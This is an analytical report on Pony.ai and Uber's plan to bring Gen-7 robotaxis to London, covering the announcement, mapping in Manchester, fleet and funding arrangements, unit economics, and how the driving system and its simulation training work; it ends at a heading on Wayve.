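# Uber and Pony.ai's plan for robotaxis in London

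## The October 2026 announcement and the terms needed to read it

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers while software does the driving, with or without a person on board to supervise. On 8 October 2026 Pony.ai, a Chinese company that develops self-driving cars and lorries, said it was working with Uber, the American ride-hailing company, to bring its robotaxis to London, where passengers would book them through Uber's app. The cars are from Pony.ai's seventh generation, or Gen-7, a name for both the driving system and the production models that use it. The companies have been partners since May 2025, and in August 2026 they set a Europe-wide target in *Pony.ai and Uber Expand Partnership to Deploy Over 2,000 Robotaxis in Europe* (2026). Zagreb, the capital of Croatia, is so far the only city in that plan where the public can book a ride.

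### What Pony.ai said on 8 October

Pony.ai published the news itself, on LinkedIn and the Chinese messaging service WeChat. The LinkedIn post, which SEEbiz's *Robotaksiji Ponyja i Ubera stižu u London* (2026) quoted in Croatian, first covers the partnership with Uber and the work of bringing Gen-7 cars to London, then the European target and the service in Zagreb. Only one sentence gives a timetable. Browning (2026), in *Uber to bring Pony AI’s robotaxis to London network alongside Wayve*, quoted it in English: "Testing is expected to start in the coming weeks". In the same sentence, Pony.ai said it looked forward to working with local and national officials "as plans progress to begin trials for self-driving vehicles" under British regulations.

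Testing is due to begin within weeks, but the trials have no stated date. The wording allows two readings of "trials". In British government guidance, a trial is road testing with a safety driver ready to take control, while an approved early service without a safety driver is a pilot. If Pony.ai was using the word in that sense, it announced only supervised driving. Browning took the company to mean trials under the new British rules for autonomous vehicles, which open the way to driverless services.

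Pony.ai did not say when the first passenger journey would take place, how many of the 2,000 cars might go to London, or which parts of the city they would serve. It did not name a fleet partner, the local company that would own or run the cars, charge and clean them, and fetch them when they break down. It also did not mention any permit that it held or had applied for. The press reports of that week do not provide these details either.

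The October announcement went slightly further than Pony.ai's earlier statements by giving an approximate date for the first tests. At MOVE 2026, a transport conference, the company's founder and chief executive, James Peng, had told Browning's publication that entering London was "definitely our ambition", but when asked for a date he answered that there were "many moving parts".

### Manchester came first

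Six days later, on 14 October, Browning (2026) reported in *Uber and Pony AI take robotaxis to Manchester* that Pony.ai's cars were mapping Manchester's streets with safety drivers behind the wheel and no passengers. The companies did not disclose how many cars they were using or when a service might begin. Transport for Greater Manchester, the region's transport authority, said it had received no applications to operate driverless taxis.

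Sia (2026), in *Pony.ai launches Gen-7 Robotaxi testing in Manchester*, relayed Pony.ai's WeChat post a day later and described the work only as testing. Both descriptions can be true of the same cars. But a reader who saw only "testing" could easily assume that software was steering the cars through Manchester traffic, when a person may do all the driving while a car is mapping.

For Manchester, Sia described a division of labour in which Pony.ai supplies the technology, Uber supplies the passengers, and Verne, a Croatian company, manages the fleet, as it already does in Zagreb. According to a March 2026 release on Business Wire, Verne was also responsible for obtaining regulatory approval for the partners' European launches. Pony.ai's October post on London did not name Verne or commit anyone to this arrangement. Verne would be a natural choice for both jobs there, and Sia wrote of applying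 the same framework across the UK.

Testing in London had probably not begun by 18 November, almost six weeks after the announcement. On that date Pony.ai published its third-quarter results through the Hong Kong stock exchange. In the filing, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩*, Pony AI Inc. (2026) told investors that it was moving ahead with deployment in London and Manchester and had started road tests in Manchester. It did not report any tests in London, and a company listing its progress for shareholders would hardly have left them out. No report of a start in London could be found up to 5 December 2026, though a handful of cars with people at the wheel could begin work without press coverage. Since "the coming weeks" sets no exact date, this is at most a small delay.

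### The two companies

Uber started in 2010 as a ride-hailing service and had recorded more than 58 billion trips by May 2025, according to the two companies' first joint release, *PONY AI Inc. and Uber Announce Strategic Partnership to Advance Autonomous Mobility*. Its ordinary cars in London are private hire vehicles, which are licensed, must be booked in advance and have licensed drivers. For some years Uber also tried to build its own self-driving cars. In March 2018, one of its test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. In December 2020, as the pandemic cut into its ride business, Uber sold the self-driving unit to Aurora Innovation, another American developer, and invested $400 million in Aurora.

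Since then Uber has relied on other companies' technology. This spares it the expense of developing a driving system, which costs a great deal for many years before it earns anything, and gives developers access to Uber's customers when they arrive in a new city. Working with several developers also keeps Uber from depending on one design. In London, Pony.ai will share the app with the British company Wayve, and Tech.eu's *Uber ups robotaxi offensive in Europe, with partnership expansion* (2026) reported plans for a pilot in Madrid with WeRide, a Chinese rival of Pony.ai. The arrangement is less secure for the developers, since Uber can still have robotaxis in London if Pony.ai never gets beyond testing there.

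Pony.ai was founded in 2016. 虎嗅网's *小马智行* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, recounts that the company launched a robotaxi programme in Guangzhou in 2018, moved into freight the following year, and depended on its lorries for a long time. In 2022, with investors leaving the industry, Peng wrote to all staff that the first aim was to survive. Even in 2024, the lorries brought in about $40 million and the robotaxis about $7 million. That year the company also gave up a side business in driver-assistance systems for ordinary cars, partly because the car models meant to use them never reached mass production.

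The robotaxi business has grown quickly since. By November 2025 Pony.ai was the only company licensed to run fully driverless services in all four of China's top-tier cities (Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen), according to the financial data firm Visible Alpha (2025). At the end of September 2026 it had 2,768 robotaxis. Robotaxis brought in $17.8 million of its $44.6 million third-quarter revenue, partly from fares and partly from cars delivered to partners. The company is still far from profitable, and its results filing shows an unaudited operating loss of $68.7 million for the quarter. It held $1.15 billion in cash and short- and long-term debt investments and used up $78 million in the quarter, so at that rate the money would last between three and four years. Lack of funds is unlikely to stop it from running a few test cars in London. A large fleet would be harder to fund, and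 Pony.ai counts on its partners to buy the cars.

### Levels, domains and drivers

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that together do the whole task of driving for a sustained period, including steering, braking, watching the road and deciding how to respond. Many private cars now steer themselves along a motorway, but this is driver assistance because the driver still has to watch the road.

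Engineers grade automated driving systems from 0 to 5 on a scale published by SAE International, a professional body. Pony.ai's robotaxis are Level 4, which means they don't need a human to take over, but only within specified places and conditions. At Level 3, a person must take back control when prompted. A Level 4 system must handle its own failures, if necessary by stopping the car somewhere reasonably safe. Level 5 removes the limits on place and conditions.

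Those limits are the operational design domain, which may specify streets, speeds, hours of the day and weather. In Guangzhou, Pony.ai's connected service area covers more than 1,000 square kilometres. Gasgoo's *Pony.ai Officially Announces Expansion into London* (2026) reports that the cars in Zagreb make trips in the city centre and to the airport. Two systems can both be Level 4 even if one works only on a few wide roads in dry daylight and the other works across a whole city in the rain. The level describes what a system is designed to do, not how well it does it, so a Level 4 car in early testing may need frequent human intervention.

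A safety driver is a trained person in the car who watches the system, can take control and stays legally responsible for the driving. In this report, "driverless" refers only to journeys with no safety driver on board. Companies and headline writers use such terms more loosely, and "autonomous" in particular can describe journeys with or without a safety driver. For example, *Uber just launched the UK's first autonomous rides in London* (Lewis, 2026) refers to Uber and Wayve rides in which the software drove but a driver remained on board.

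### One London trip, four times over

In June 2025 Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, called London "one of the world's busiest and most complex urban environments" (Fortune, 2025). For example, suppose a woman wants to travel the few miles from King's Cross station to the Royal London Hospital in Whitechapel on a wet Thursday evening. The route climbs Pentonville Road to Angel, follows City Road to the Old Street junction, where cyclists and buses arrive from several sides, and continues through Shoreditch to Whitechapel Road, where a street market lines the pavement opposite the hospital.

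She cannot take this trip while Pony.ai is mapping, because the car carries no passengers. A member of staff drives the route, probably many times, while the car's sensors record the kerbs, lanes, traffic lights and bus-lane signs. Engineers turn the recordings into a detailed map, which the software can later compare with live sensor data. Progress at this stage means mapping more streets, and a company can map all of London without showing that its software can drive there.

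In supervised testing, the software drives with a safety driver at the wheel, and the public cannot yet ride. For example, a delivery van may have stopped near Old Street, where the only way past is to cross into the oncoming lane between cyclists. The software may find a gap, or it may wait behind the van until the safety driver loses patience and takes over. Engineers log the takeover, replay it in simulation and change the software. The number of takeovers per mile is an imperfect measure of the software's quality because it depends heavily on which streets the company chooses and how cautious its safety drivers are.

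Once supervised passenger rides begin, she can book the car in the app. A safety driver is still on board, so the van is no more dangerous than before, but the car now has to carry a member of the public. It has to find her outside a crowded station and let her out near the hospital, on a road where stopping is restricted, and she may be on crutches. Wayve's rides with Uber reached this stage in September 2026. They can show whether people will book and pay for such a car, but not that it is safe on its own, because a person was there to prevent the worst mistakes and nobody can be certain afterwards which of them the software would have made.

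In a driverless service the front seats are empty. If a van blocks the road, the software has to get past it or wait somewhere sensible. Staff in an operations centre may advise the software, but they do not steer the car. If a passenger feels ill or shuts her coat in the door, there is no driver in the car to notice. The company also needs official permission that a test with a safety driver does not require, and Transport for London has a say in whether a service in London gets it. The British government opened applications for early driverless services in May 2026.

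The stages do not always happen in that order. In Zagreb the partners opened a commercial service in April 2026 and started driverless journeys in September, at first only for invited passengers. *小马智行Robotaxi将于伦敦启动道路测试，计划在欧洲五城部署超2000辆* (刘, 2026) describes the driverless route as linking a business district with the airport. In Dubai, Pony.ai tested on the road for months, then removed the safety driver before charging any fares, according to the company's *Pony.ai Advances Dual-engine Business Strategy with Dubai Driverless Robotaxi Deployment*. Neither case gives a timetable for London, where the streets and regulators are different. Pony.ai was still mapping Manchester in mid-October, and there is no evidence yet that it has started mapping London.

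The plan's progress will depend on matters that Pony.ai's post hardly covered. One is whether anyone has firmly agreed to buy and run the cars. Others are whether the Gen-7 system can handle a junction like Old Street in the rain, what happens when it cannot, which permissions each stage needs, and who can refuse them. Pony.ai's long record comes mostly from Chinese cities, where traffic keeps to the right, and it is unclear how much of it applies to London, or whether the companies already driving there are a better guide. It also matters whether the cars would injure fewer people than human drivers do and, if so, whether Londoners, including the many who drive for a living, want them on the roads.

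## What the companies have promised for Europe, and who pays

The companies first planned to launch in the Middle East, not Europe. In *PONY AI Inc. and Uber Announce Strategic Partnership to Advance Autonomous Mobility* (May 2025), they expected to start in "a key market in the Middle East" later that year and hoped to add other countries afterwards. That November, in Pony.ai's *Third Quarter 2025 Earnings Conference Call* (2025), Peng still described entering the Middle East with Uber as an aim. The companies still listed the region among their plans in August 2026, so they had apparently missed the only date in their first announcement by more than seven months.

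The companies turned to Europe in March 2026 with *Verne, Pony.ai, and Uber Partner to Launch Europe’s First Commercial Robotaxi Service*. This more specific agreement named Zagreb as the city and the Arcfox Alpha T5 as the car, and it made Verne the owner and operator of the fleet. Plans beyond Zagreb were less definite. The partners would "potentially" expand to other European cities and planned a fleet of thousands "over the next few years". They said Uber "intends to invest" in Verne but gave no sum.

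Paid rides in Zagreb began on 8 April, on Verne's own app. Pony.ai promised in *Pony.ai Advances Global Deployment with Launch of Europe's First Commercial Robotaxi Service* (2026) that Uber's app would follow soon. It was still "coming soon" in mid-August, but by 8 October Browning reported that passengers were booking through Uber. The partners took more than four months to connect an app to a service that was already running, which is probably the easiest part of their plan for London.

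### How firm the 2,000 cars are

On 14 August 2026 the two companies announced in *Pony.ai and Uber Expand Partnership to Deploy Over 2,000 Robotaxis in Europe* that they had "plans to collaborate on the deployment" of more than 2,000 cars in Zagreb and four other European cities. They did not name the four cities or give a date for the full fleet, and they left who would buy the cars to be decided in each market.

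Four days later, Pony.ai called the 2,000 a "contracted deployment" in a stock exchange filing, *Unaudited Financial Results for the Second Quarter* (2026). Peng told analysts the same day, in the *Second Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), that the number was "under the current contract" and made Pony.ai Uber's largest self-driving partner in Europe. There is little reason to doubt that a contract exists, since a listed company that invented one would risk being sued. But only Pony.ai has called the deployment contracted, and the statement Uber put its name to refers to "plans".

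The 2,000 cars are part of a larger total that Pony.ai has described less consistently. It counts more than 4,000 cars for markets outside China, from Uber and other partners together. On the August call, Peng described these as "commitments" that the company had "secured". That day's filing put them "under agreements in negotiation", and a post on the company's blog, *Pony.ai Reports Record Growth in Paid Robotaxi Services*, called them "planned and potential". In November, in *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩*, the company again wrote that the 4,000 were under negotiation, and it included its work in London and Manchester in that category.

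Most likely, Uber and Pony.ai have signed a general agreement that includes the 2,000 figure and still have to settle the orders for each city. Nothing in the August release or filing indicates whether Uber must pay if the cars never arrive, whether Pony.ai must deliver by a certain year, or whether anyone has ordered any cars for London. Until a buyer for London comes forward, the figure is best treated as an aim that both companies have reason to pursue.

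London and Manchester are almost certainly among the four unnamed cities. *小马智行2026年三季度营收2.99亿，同比增长75.2%* (杨, 2026) listed Zagreb, London and Manchester as places where the five-city plan with Uber was taking shape. Pony.ai intends its cars in both English cities for Uber's app, and it is hard to see what other programme they could belong to. That leaves two cities unidentified. Splitting the 2,000 cars evenly would give each of the five cities 400, but the companies have not promised to do so.

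The full fleet is probably years away. Pony.ai's finance chief, Leo Wang, told analysts that the overseas cars would bring growth over several years, "for 2026 and beyond". On the August call, its technology chief, Tiancheng Lou, gave a technical reason for going slowly. A ride-hailing car covers about 300 kilometres a day, he said, so a system that crashes once every thousand kilometres can get through a demonstration, but 100 such cars would crash about 30 times a day. (Lou put it at ten, which is too low on these figures.) Regulators allow a bigger fleet only after a small one has proved safe, and a company can't shorten the wait by putting thousands of cars on the street at once. "Fleet size and time are not interchangeable," he said. He was warning newer competitors, but the point also applies to Pony.ai in a city where it has no record.

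### Who does the work and who carries the risk

Pony.ai calls its arrangement with partners the joint deployment model. It supplies the technology and teaches the partners how to run a robotaxi service. Uber handles bookings, payments and complaints, and a fleet partner looks after the cars. One company may fill two of these roles. In Singapore, the transport company ComfortDelGro runs the fleet and also takes bookings through its own app. The company that operates the cars need not own them, though in Zagreb Verne owns and operates them.

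Pony.ai sells each car to a partner and books the price as revenue on delivery. It then collects either a share of the fares or a software licence fee for as long as the car is in service. "Our partners fund the fleet," Peng told analysts. Wang added that Pony.ai would spend its own capital on cars in its main Chinese markets, which implies that someone else will pay for London's.

The companies have not published how they would divide losses in London, but much of it follows from who owns what:

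- **Vehicles.** The owner pays for the car and bears its loss of value. A robotaxi is worth much less without the software, so the owner also depends on Pony.ai staying in business.
- **Idle time.** A parked car still needs insurance and a parking space, and the owner or operator has to pay for them. Pony.ai loses income too if it takes a share of fares, but not if the partner owes a fixed licence fee. Uber loses at most its commission, and it can often earn that by sending a human driver instead.
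- **Accidents.** Pony.ai counts insurance among the running costs of a car. In China the premium per car fell by 19% at the latest renewal, to about 40% of the premium for a taxi with a human driver. British insurers have no such record to work from. Who finally pays for a crash that the software caused will depend on the partners' contracts as well as on the law.
- **Regulatory delay.** A partner that has already bought cars suffers most if a permit is late. If no partner buys until the permit arrives, Pony.ai has engineers and safety drivers to pay in Britain and no sales to set against them.

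Uber has the most comfortable position of the three because it can turn to other suppliers, including Baidu in Dubai. When a Bank of America analyst asked Peng why Uber had chosen Pony.ai for Europe, he cited technology that was reliable at scale and a low total cost per mile. Uber can test both claims in London by running two suppliers in one app, and use the results when it next negotiates terms.

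Uber does have some money at stake. It bought shares in Pony.ai's Hong Kong offering in November 2025 and may by now have invested in Verne. Pony.ai has avoided depending on Uber alone. It is working with the Estonian ride-hailing company Bolt and the carmaker Stellantis in Luxembourg, and it has a preliminary agreement with another ride-hailing company, inDrive, for Kazakhstan.

### The fleet so far, against the targets

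Pony.ai had 1,975 robotaxis worldwide on 30 June 2026, slightly fewer than the number it and Uber proposed for Europe six weeks later. By 30 September it had 2,768.

Reports give Pony.ai's fleet target for the end of 2026 as either 3,000 or 3,500 cars, and both numbers were correct when published. Caixin's *Pony AI Plans to Triple Robotaxi Fleet to 3,000 by 2026* (2025) gave the target the company set that November. Peng repeated it in March in the *Fourth Quarter and Full Year 2025 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), and by August the company had raised it to more than 3,500. The November 2026 filing gives 3,500. Pony.ai added 793 cars in the third quarter and needs another 732 in the fourth, so it will probably reach the target or come very close.

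At the third quarter's production rate, 2,000 cars would take less than eight months to build. Manufacturing capacity is therefore unlikely to limit the European rollout, although much of this year's output is already intended for China. Pony.ai and Toyota planned to put 1,000 cars into large Chinese cities in 2026, according to *Pony.ai Drives Commercialization at Scale with Lower-Cost Robotaxis* (2026).

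Pony.ai has a good record on fleet targets. It aimed for 1,000 cars by the end of 2025 and passed 1,159, according to *Pony.ai Expands Robotaxi Commercialization With ATBB*. Meeting such targets is unusual in this industry. In November 2017, Uber made a deal with Volvo for up to 24,000 cars, to be delivered between 2019 and 2021 for its own self-driving fleet, but it sold its self-driving unit before the delivery period ended. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, announced in March 2018 that it would take up to 20,000 Jaguars, mostly within two years, but its entire fleet was about 2,500 cars in late 2025.

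Pony.ai's success has been in producing cars. Its executives add cars to the fleet total as they leave the assembly line, and on the August call Wang spoke of "approximately 2,000 vehicles produced". A target for cars built is easier to hit than one for cars that carry passengers, because it depends on the company and its manufacturers rather than on a transport authority. The only launch date in the first agreement with Uber depended on outsiders, and the partners missed it.

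Pony.ai also aims to have deployments in 20 cities by the end of 2026, a target that bears on London. A few test cars may be enough to count, since the company already lists Hangzhou and Chongqing as deployments though it has only just started there. This gives it a reason to open in new cities quickly and on a small scale.

### What one car earns in China

Pony.ai has published the average daily revenue of its Gen-7 cars in two Chinese cities. In Guangzhou in November 2025, a car averaged 299 yuan a day after discounts and refunds, from 23 trips, or 13 yuan a trip. In Shenzhen in February 2026, the average was 338 yuan, also from 23 trips, or just under 15 yuan a trip. On the best day in March, it was 394 yuan from 25 trips. At these rates, a car working around the clock would start a trip about once an hour.

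The company reports that its cars break even at these levels. Wang listed costs including hardware depreciation, charging, remote assistance, ground staff, maintenance, insurance, parking and network fees. He did not give amounts, but if 299 yuan a day was enough to break even in Guangzhou, running a car there must cost about that much or slightly less.

Both averages come from short periods. Pony.ai had just opened its commercial Gen-7 service in Guangzhou when it gave the first one. The Shenzhen month included the Chinese New Year holiday, when Peng himself said demand surged. Nobody outside the company has checked either figure.

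Huxiu's *小马智行2026年Q3营收2.99亿元创新高，Robotaxi收入同比增长165.4%但盈利未转正* (2026) points out that the break-even calculation for each car excludes research at head office, the cost of starting up in a new city and expansion abroad. If all 2,768 cars earned the Shenzhen average every day for a year, they would take in about $51 million, most of which would go on running the cars. Pony.ai's operating expenses in the third quarter alone were $76.6 million, or about $306 million a year at that rate.

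Pony.ai cannot cover its overheads by adding cars that only break even. It needs places where a trip earns much more than it costs, and the November filing describes the push into London and Manchester as a focus on markets with high fares.

### The same car in London

Pony.ai has published no fares or costs for London, so the example below rests on assumptions. It is meant to show which of them matter most.

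This estimate assumes an average fare of £12 after tax and discounts, and 15 trips a day, fewer than in Guangzhou because London traffic is slow and trips may be longer. It also assumes that Uber keeps 25% and that the car costs £55,000 and lasts five years, which comes to £30 a day. Electricity, insurance, parking, cleaning, repairs and data add an assumed £45 a day. For simplicity, these costs stay the same however many trips the car makes.

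Staffing is the only item based on published figures. Lou told analysts that three people on the ground can keep 100 cars running, and in late 2025 he expected one remote assistant to cover 30 cars by the end of that year. Those figures add up to just over six people per 100 cars. He did not explain whether he meant posts filled day and night or individual employees. The example uses the first reading, which is more expensive, at an assumed £20 an hour including the employer's costs. That adds £30 per car per day and brings the total to £105.

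| Case (per car per day) | Fares | Uber's share | Costs | Left for the owner and Pony.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case: 15 trips at £12 | £180 | £45 | £105 | £30 |
| Lower fare: 15 trips at £9 | £135 | £34 | £105 | −£4 |
| Less use: 10 trips at £12 | £120 | £30 | £105 | −£15 |
| Guangzhou's pace: 23 trips at £12 | £276 | £69 | £105 | £102 |
| More staff: 20 posts per 100 cars | £180 | £45 | £171 | −£36 |
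| Safety driver on board for 16 hours | £180 | £45 | £425 | −£290 |

In the starting case, the car makes a small profit of £30, which the owner and Pony.ai have to divide. The car needs 12 trips a day before there is anything to divide. Uber strongly influences how many trips the car gets because its app assigns each request to Pony.ai, Wayve or one of Uber's human drivers. An owner who bought 400 cars would be relying on Uber to keep them busy, though as far as outsiders know, Uber has no duty to do so.

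London's main attraction is its higher fares. At an assumed nine yuan to the pound, a trip in Guangzhou brings in about £1.44, so a £12 London fare is roughly eight times as much. On these assumptions, costs in London are only about three times as high. If Pony.ai could make nearly as many trips as it does in China at London prices, the business would be very profitable. But competition between robotaxis would push fares down, and a 25% cut would be enough to eliminate the surplus.

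The last row of the table applies to any service that starts with safety drivers. On these assumptions, fifty cars with safety drivers would lose about £5.3 million a year. The companies can accept that for a while as a cost of entering the market, but somebody has to fund the losses, which grow each month that the companies wait for permission to remove the drivers.

### Letting others buy the cars

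Pony.ai argues that an "asset-light" business, in which partners own most of the cars, lets it grow without tying up its own money. Local companies also bring depots, mechanics and contacts with the authorities that a newcomer from Guangzhou would need years to build. In China, its buyers include the taxi group Xihu in Shenzhen and the ride-hailing company Sunlight Mobility. These companies know what a taxi earns, so their willingness to pay for the cars is better evidence for the model than Pony.ai's press releases, although Pony.ai has not disclosed what guarantees it gave them.

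Selling the cars would save Pony.ai some capital, but it could afford to own them. At the £55,000 assumed above, 2,000 cars would cost £110 million, about an eighth of the cash and debt investments it held in September. The sale mainly passes on the risk that the cars stand idle, and a partner that understands this will want a low price or some kind of promise in return.

Huxiu also questions Pony.ai's growth. In the first nine months of 2026, the company's product revenue rose 124.5% and its service revenue rose 66%, and most of the product growth came from robotaxis delivered to partners. Pony.ai is paid the sale price of each car only once. If the partners find that the cars earn too little, they won't order more, and the licence fees and fare shares that were supposed to follow will be small. The article also notes that WeRide, which had more than 1,800 cars by the end of July, is offering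 a similar arrangement to the same kinds of partner.

Pony.ai's net profits and losses are a poor guide to how its business is doing. The company made its first quarterly net profit at the end of 2025, mainly because its investments in other companies had gained value. In the third quarter of 2026 it had a net loss of $136.3 million, about twice its operating loss, mainly because securities it held had lost value. The operating loss was only $1 million smaller than a year earlier, although revenue had grown by about 75%.

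At its present rate of spending, Pony.ai would run out of money before the end of the five years a robotaxi needs to pay for itself in the example above. This should concern a fleet partner in London more than it concerns Uber, because whoever buys the cars is relying on Pony.ai to cut its losses or raise more money before the cars wear out. So far Verne is the only company publicly known to have taken on a Pony.ai fleet for Uber in Europe, and it did so in a much smaller city than London.

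## The seventh-generation car: sensors, software, remote help and data

Pony.ai fits the Gen-7 system to three cars, and a fleet partner in London could in principle choose any of them. They are the Arcfox Alpha T5 from the Chinese carmaker BAIC, the Aion V from GAC, which is also Chinese, and the Toyota bZ4X. The Aion V had a permit for road tests by mid-2025, according to AAP's *Pony.ai Accelerates Gen-7 Robotaxi Deployment with Road Testing Launch in China's Guangdong*. The Toyota began pilot operations in Guangzhou only on 16 November 2026, according to Gasgoo's *Pony.ai Launches 7th-Gen bZ4X Robotaxi Pilot Operations in Guangzhou* (2026).

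Reports from Manchester do not name the model being tested there. It is most likely the Arcfox, because the same three partners already use it in Croatia. But Croatia drives on the right, and Toyota already sells the ordinary bZ4X in Britain with right-hand drive, so the bZ4X might be the better car for London. A left-hand-drive car is legal in Britain and good enough for mapping, but it is a poor choice for months of supervised testing because the safety driver sits next to the kerb and sees less oncoming traffic when passing a stopped bus.

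### Sensors, computer and cost

Each Gen-7 car has 34 sensors, which Gasgoo's *Pony.ai unveils seventh-generation Robotaxis at AUTO SHANGHAI 2025* (2025) lists by type. Most are cameras, radars or lidars. Lidars measure distance by timing the return of laser pulses. The rest are four microphones, two water sensors and a collision sensor. The table compares the main types with those on the previous-generation car, which Pony.ai describes on its *Robotaxi* page.

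| Sensor | Sixth generation | Gen-7 | Good at | Weak in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | 7 | 9 | Distance and shape, day or night | Heavy rain and spray |
| Camera | 11 | 14 | Colours, signs, signals, gestures | Glare, darkness, dirt on the lens |
| Radar | 3 | 4 | Distance and speed, even in fog | Fine detail |

The sensor types overlap on purpose. If low sun blinds a camera on Pentonville Road, the lidar still measures the distance to the bus in front, though it can't detect whether the traffic light is red.

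Four NVIDIA Orin X chips process the data. ChinaEVHome's *Pony.ai Debuts Seventh-Gen Robotaxi with 1016 TOPS, Cuts Cost 70%* (2025) gives their combined speed as 1,016 trillion operations a second, which doesn't measure how well the car drives. Pony.ai has already announced a successor that uses NVIDIA's newer Thor chip, according to AAP's *Pony.ai Announces New Generation Autonomous Driving Compute Platform*. A buyer of a London fleet would want to know how long Pony.ai will keep improving software for the older chips.

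Pony.ai reports that the parts for the driving kit cost 70% less than those of the sixth generation. According to Automotive World, the cost of the computer fell 80% and that of solid-state lidar fell 68%. Peng told reporters that the cars cost 20% to 30% less than Waymo's but gave no dollar amounts, according to TechNode's *China's Waymo rival Pony.ai slashes self-driving stack cost by 70%* (2025). The same article put the production cost of a Waymo car at $100,000 to $200,000, so Peng's remark would fit any cost from $70,000 to $160,000. The £55,000 assumed earlier for a London car is close to the bottom of that range.

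The kit has a design life of 10 years or 600,000 kilometres, according to China Daily's *Pony.ai debuts new robotaxi system at Auto Shanghai* (2025). At 300 kilometres a day, Lou's figure for a ride-hailing car, it would reach the distance limit in about five and a half years. It would last somewhat longer in slow London traffic.

A driverless car also needs backup systems for braking, steering and powering its computers. NVIDIA described an earlier Pony.ai computer, also built on Orin chips, as having "redundancy and diversity", which means duplicate parts and parts of different designs, so that a single flaw does not disable them all. The Gen-7 computer comes from the same line and very likely has both. But "redundancy" can describe anything from a second power cable to a complete second driving system. It would be more useful to know how long the car can keep steering after its main computer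 fails, and which sensors would still work.

### Meeting a van on a narrow street

Suppose a Pony.ai car is travelling at 20 miles an hour down a side street in Whitechapel, where parked cars on both sides leave a lane about three metres wide. A delivery van turns in 60 metres ahead and approaches at the same speed. They can't pass each other in that lane, but there is a clear stretch of kerb on the left, at a garage entrance 25 metres ahead. They are closing at about 18 metres a second and would meet in a little over three seconds. The steps below follow the usual design for robotaxis that rely on lidar and detailed maps, though Gen-7's software may divide the work differently.

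The lidar detects the van as a cluster of points. A pulse takes about 0.4 microseconds to travel 60 metres and back, and thousands of pulses together trace the van's outline. Radar measures the van's speed from the change in the echo's frequency. The cameras show that it is a van and whether its indicator is flashing, and perhaps whether its driver is waving. The software combines all this into one object with a size, position and speed, and does the same for a cyclist behind the van and a pair of feet beneath a parked lorry.

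The car also has to locate itself precisely. Satellite positioning can be several metres wrong among tall buildings, which is enough to put the car on the pavement. So the software matches the walls, kerbs and lamp posts in the lidar data against a stored map, which usually gives the car's position to within about ten centimetres. The map contains the garage entrance but not the skip that a builder left in front of it this morning, so the live sensor data have to take priority over the map.

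Next, the software predicts what everyone else will do. The van may keep coming, slow down or stop to make a delivery, and the software assigns a probability to each. The Highway Code tells drivers to give way before passing parked cars on their own side, but this doesn't settle who goes first when cars are parked on both sides. London drivers often flash their headlights to let the other driver through, although the Code warns against treating a flash as an invitation to proceed.

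The car then compares possible paths. Suppose pulling in and waiting would delay it by 10 seconds, while carrying on would cause no delay if the van gives way and a two-minute delay if the vehicles end up nose to nose. If *p* is the probability that the van gives way, the average delay from carrying on is (1 − *p*) × 120 seconds. That is less than 10 seconds only when *p* is above about 0.92, so the car should pull in unless the software's estimate of *p* is higher than that. The car needs about 18 metres to stop, allowing half a second for processing and then gentle braking, so it can reach the entrance in time. A real system would also count the risk of injury, which would make it even more cautious.

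But two cautious cars can get stuck. *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London's narrow streets* (The Irish Times, 2026) cites a London driver who described a traffic jam near Tower Bridge that began when two self-driving cars met on a one-lane road. Neither could find a way out until the safety drivers took over. This is one man's account, and the cars were not Pony.ai's, as the company had not announced any tests in London at the time. Still, cars often meet like this in London, and without a gap to pull into, one has to reverse, possibly towards a cyclist or another car behind it.

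If one lidar fails while the car is pulling in, the neighbouring sensors may cover most of the gap, and the car can slow down and finish the manoeuvre. If the main computer fails, the backup has to bring the car to a stop. Engineers call a safe stopped state a minimal risk condition. Stopping in a three-metre-wide lane protects the passengers but blocks the street, so an ambulance behind the car would have to find another route.

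### Training, and driving on the left

Pony.ai trains its driving software partly in simulation, as The Robot Report noted. Its main tool is PonyWorld, which the company calls a world model and upgraded to a second version in 2026, according to *Pony.ai Drives Commercialization at Scale with Lower-Cost Robotaxis*. A world model learns from recorded driving how street scenes tend to develop, and can generate new ones. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, the driving software tries a manoeuvre in simulation, receives a score for safety and progress, and changes slightly to score better next time. Over millions of attempts, it can learn to drive better than the people whose recordings it started from.

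Rare events are the main reason to use simulation. Twenty test cars each driving 150 kilometres a day in London would together cover 3,000 kilometres a day. They would encounter a type of near miss that happens once every 100,000 kilometres about once a month. A simulator can repeat it thousands of times overnight with variations, such as a faster van, a wetter road or a child behind a parked lorry.

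Simulated road users have to behave like real ones, though. If simulated van drivers in Whitechapel give way as often as real van drivers do in Guangzhou, the software will learn a way of driving that scores well in simulation but doesn't work in London. Recordings from London can correct this, which is one reason supervised testing there takes time even for a company with thousands of cars elsewhere.

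Engineers can do some of the adaptation simply by mirroring recorded scenes, which gives the software practice in keeping left and going clockwise round roundabouts. But mirroring alone would introduce mistakes. Drivers in China may usually turn right at a red light after giving way, and mirrored scenes would show them turning left on red, which is illegal in Britain. Mirroring also turns the text on signs and number plates backwards, and the software needs real examples of British ones, including signs for speed limits in miles an hour and for bus lanes that apply only at certain times.

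At a zebra crossing, drivers must stop for anyone who has stepped onto it, and since 2022, under the Highway Code, they should also give way to people waiting to cross. The software therefore has to recognise the crossing and also judge whether someone standing at the kerb wants to cross or is reading their phone. If the car stops for everyone, other drivers will start to overtake it. At some signal-controlled crossings, cars may proceed on a flashing amber light only if nobody is still on the crossing.

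Pony.ai has some experience with left-hand traffic through its partnership with ComfortDelGro in Singapore, where cars are right-hand drive and many of the road rules have British origins. That should help with basic positioning and turns. It is less help with the van, because Singapore's roads are mostly wider and better marked than those around Whitechapel.

In September 2026 Peng told Tsui (2026), in *Pony.ai’s CEO thinks robotaxis will be widespread within five years*, that the technology problem was "pretty much already solved". That is a reasonable claim about wide roads in Shenzhen, where the cars already carry passengers without anyone at the wheel. Engineering documents can't establish it for London. They can show that nine lidars cover every side of the car, but not that the software will recognise a cyclist in a dark raincoat, and a simulation score depends on the simulator. No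 results from British roads had appeared by early December 2026. The British pilot guidance allows for the limits of documents by adding spot tests on roads, tracks and simulators to the review of a company's paperwork.

### How Wayve's approach differs

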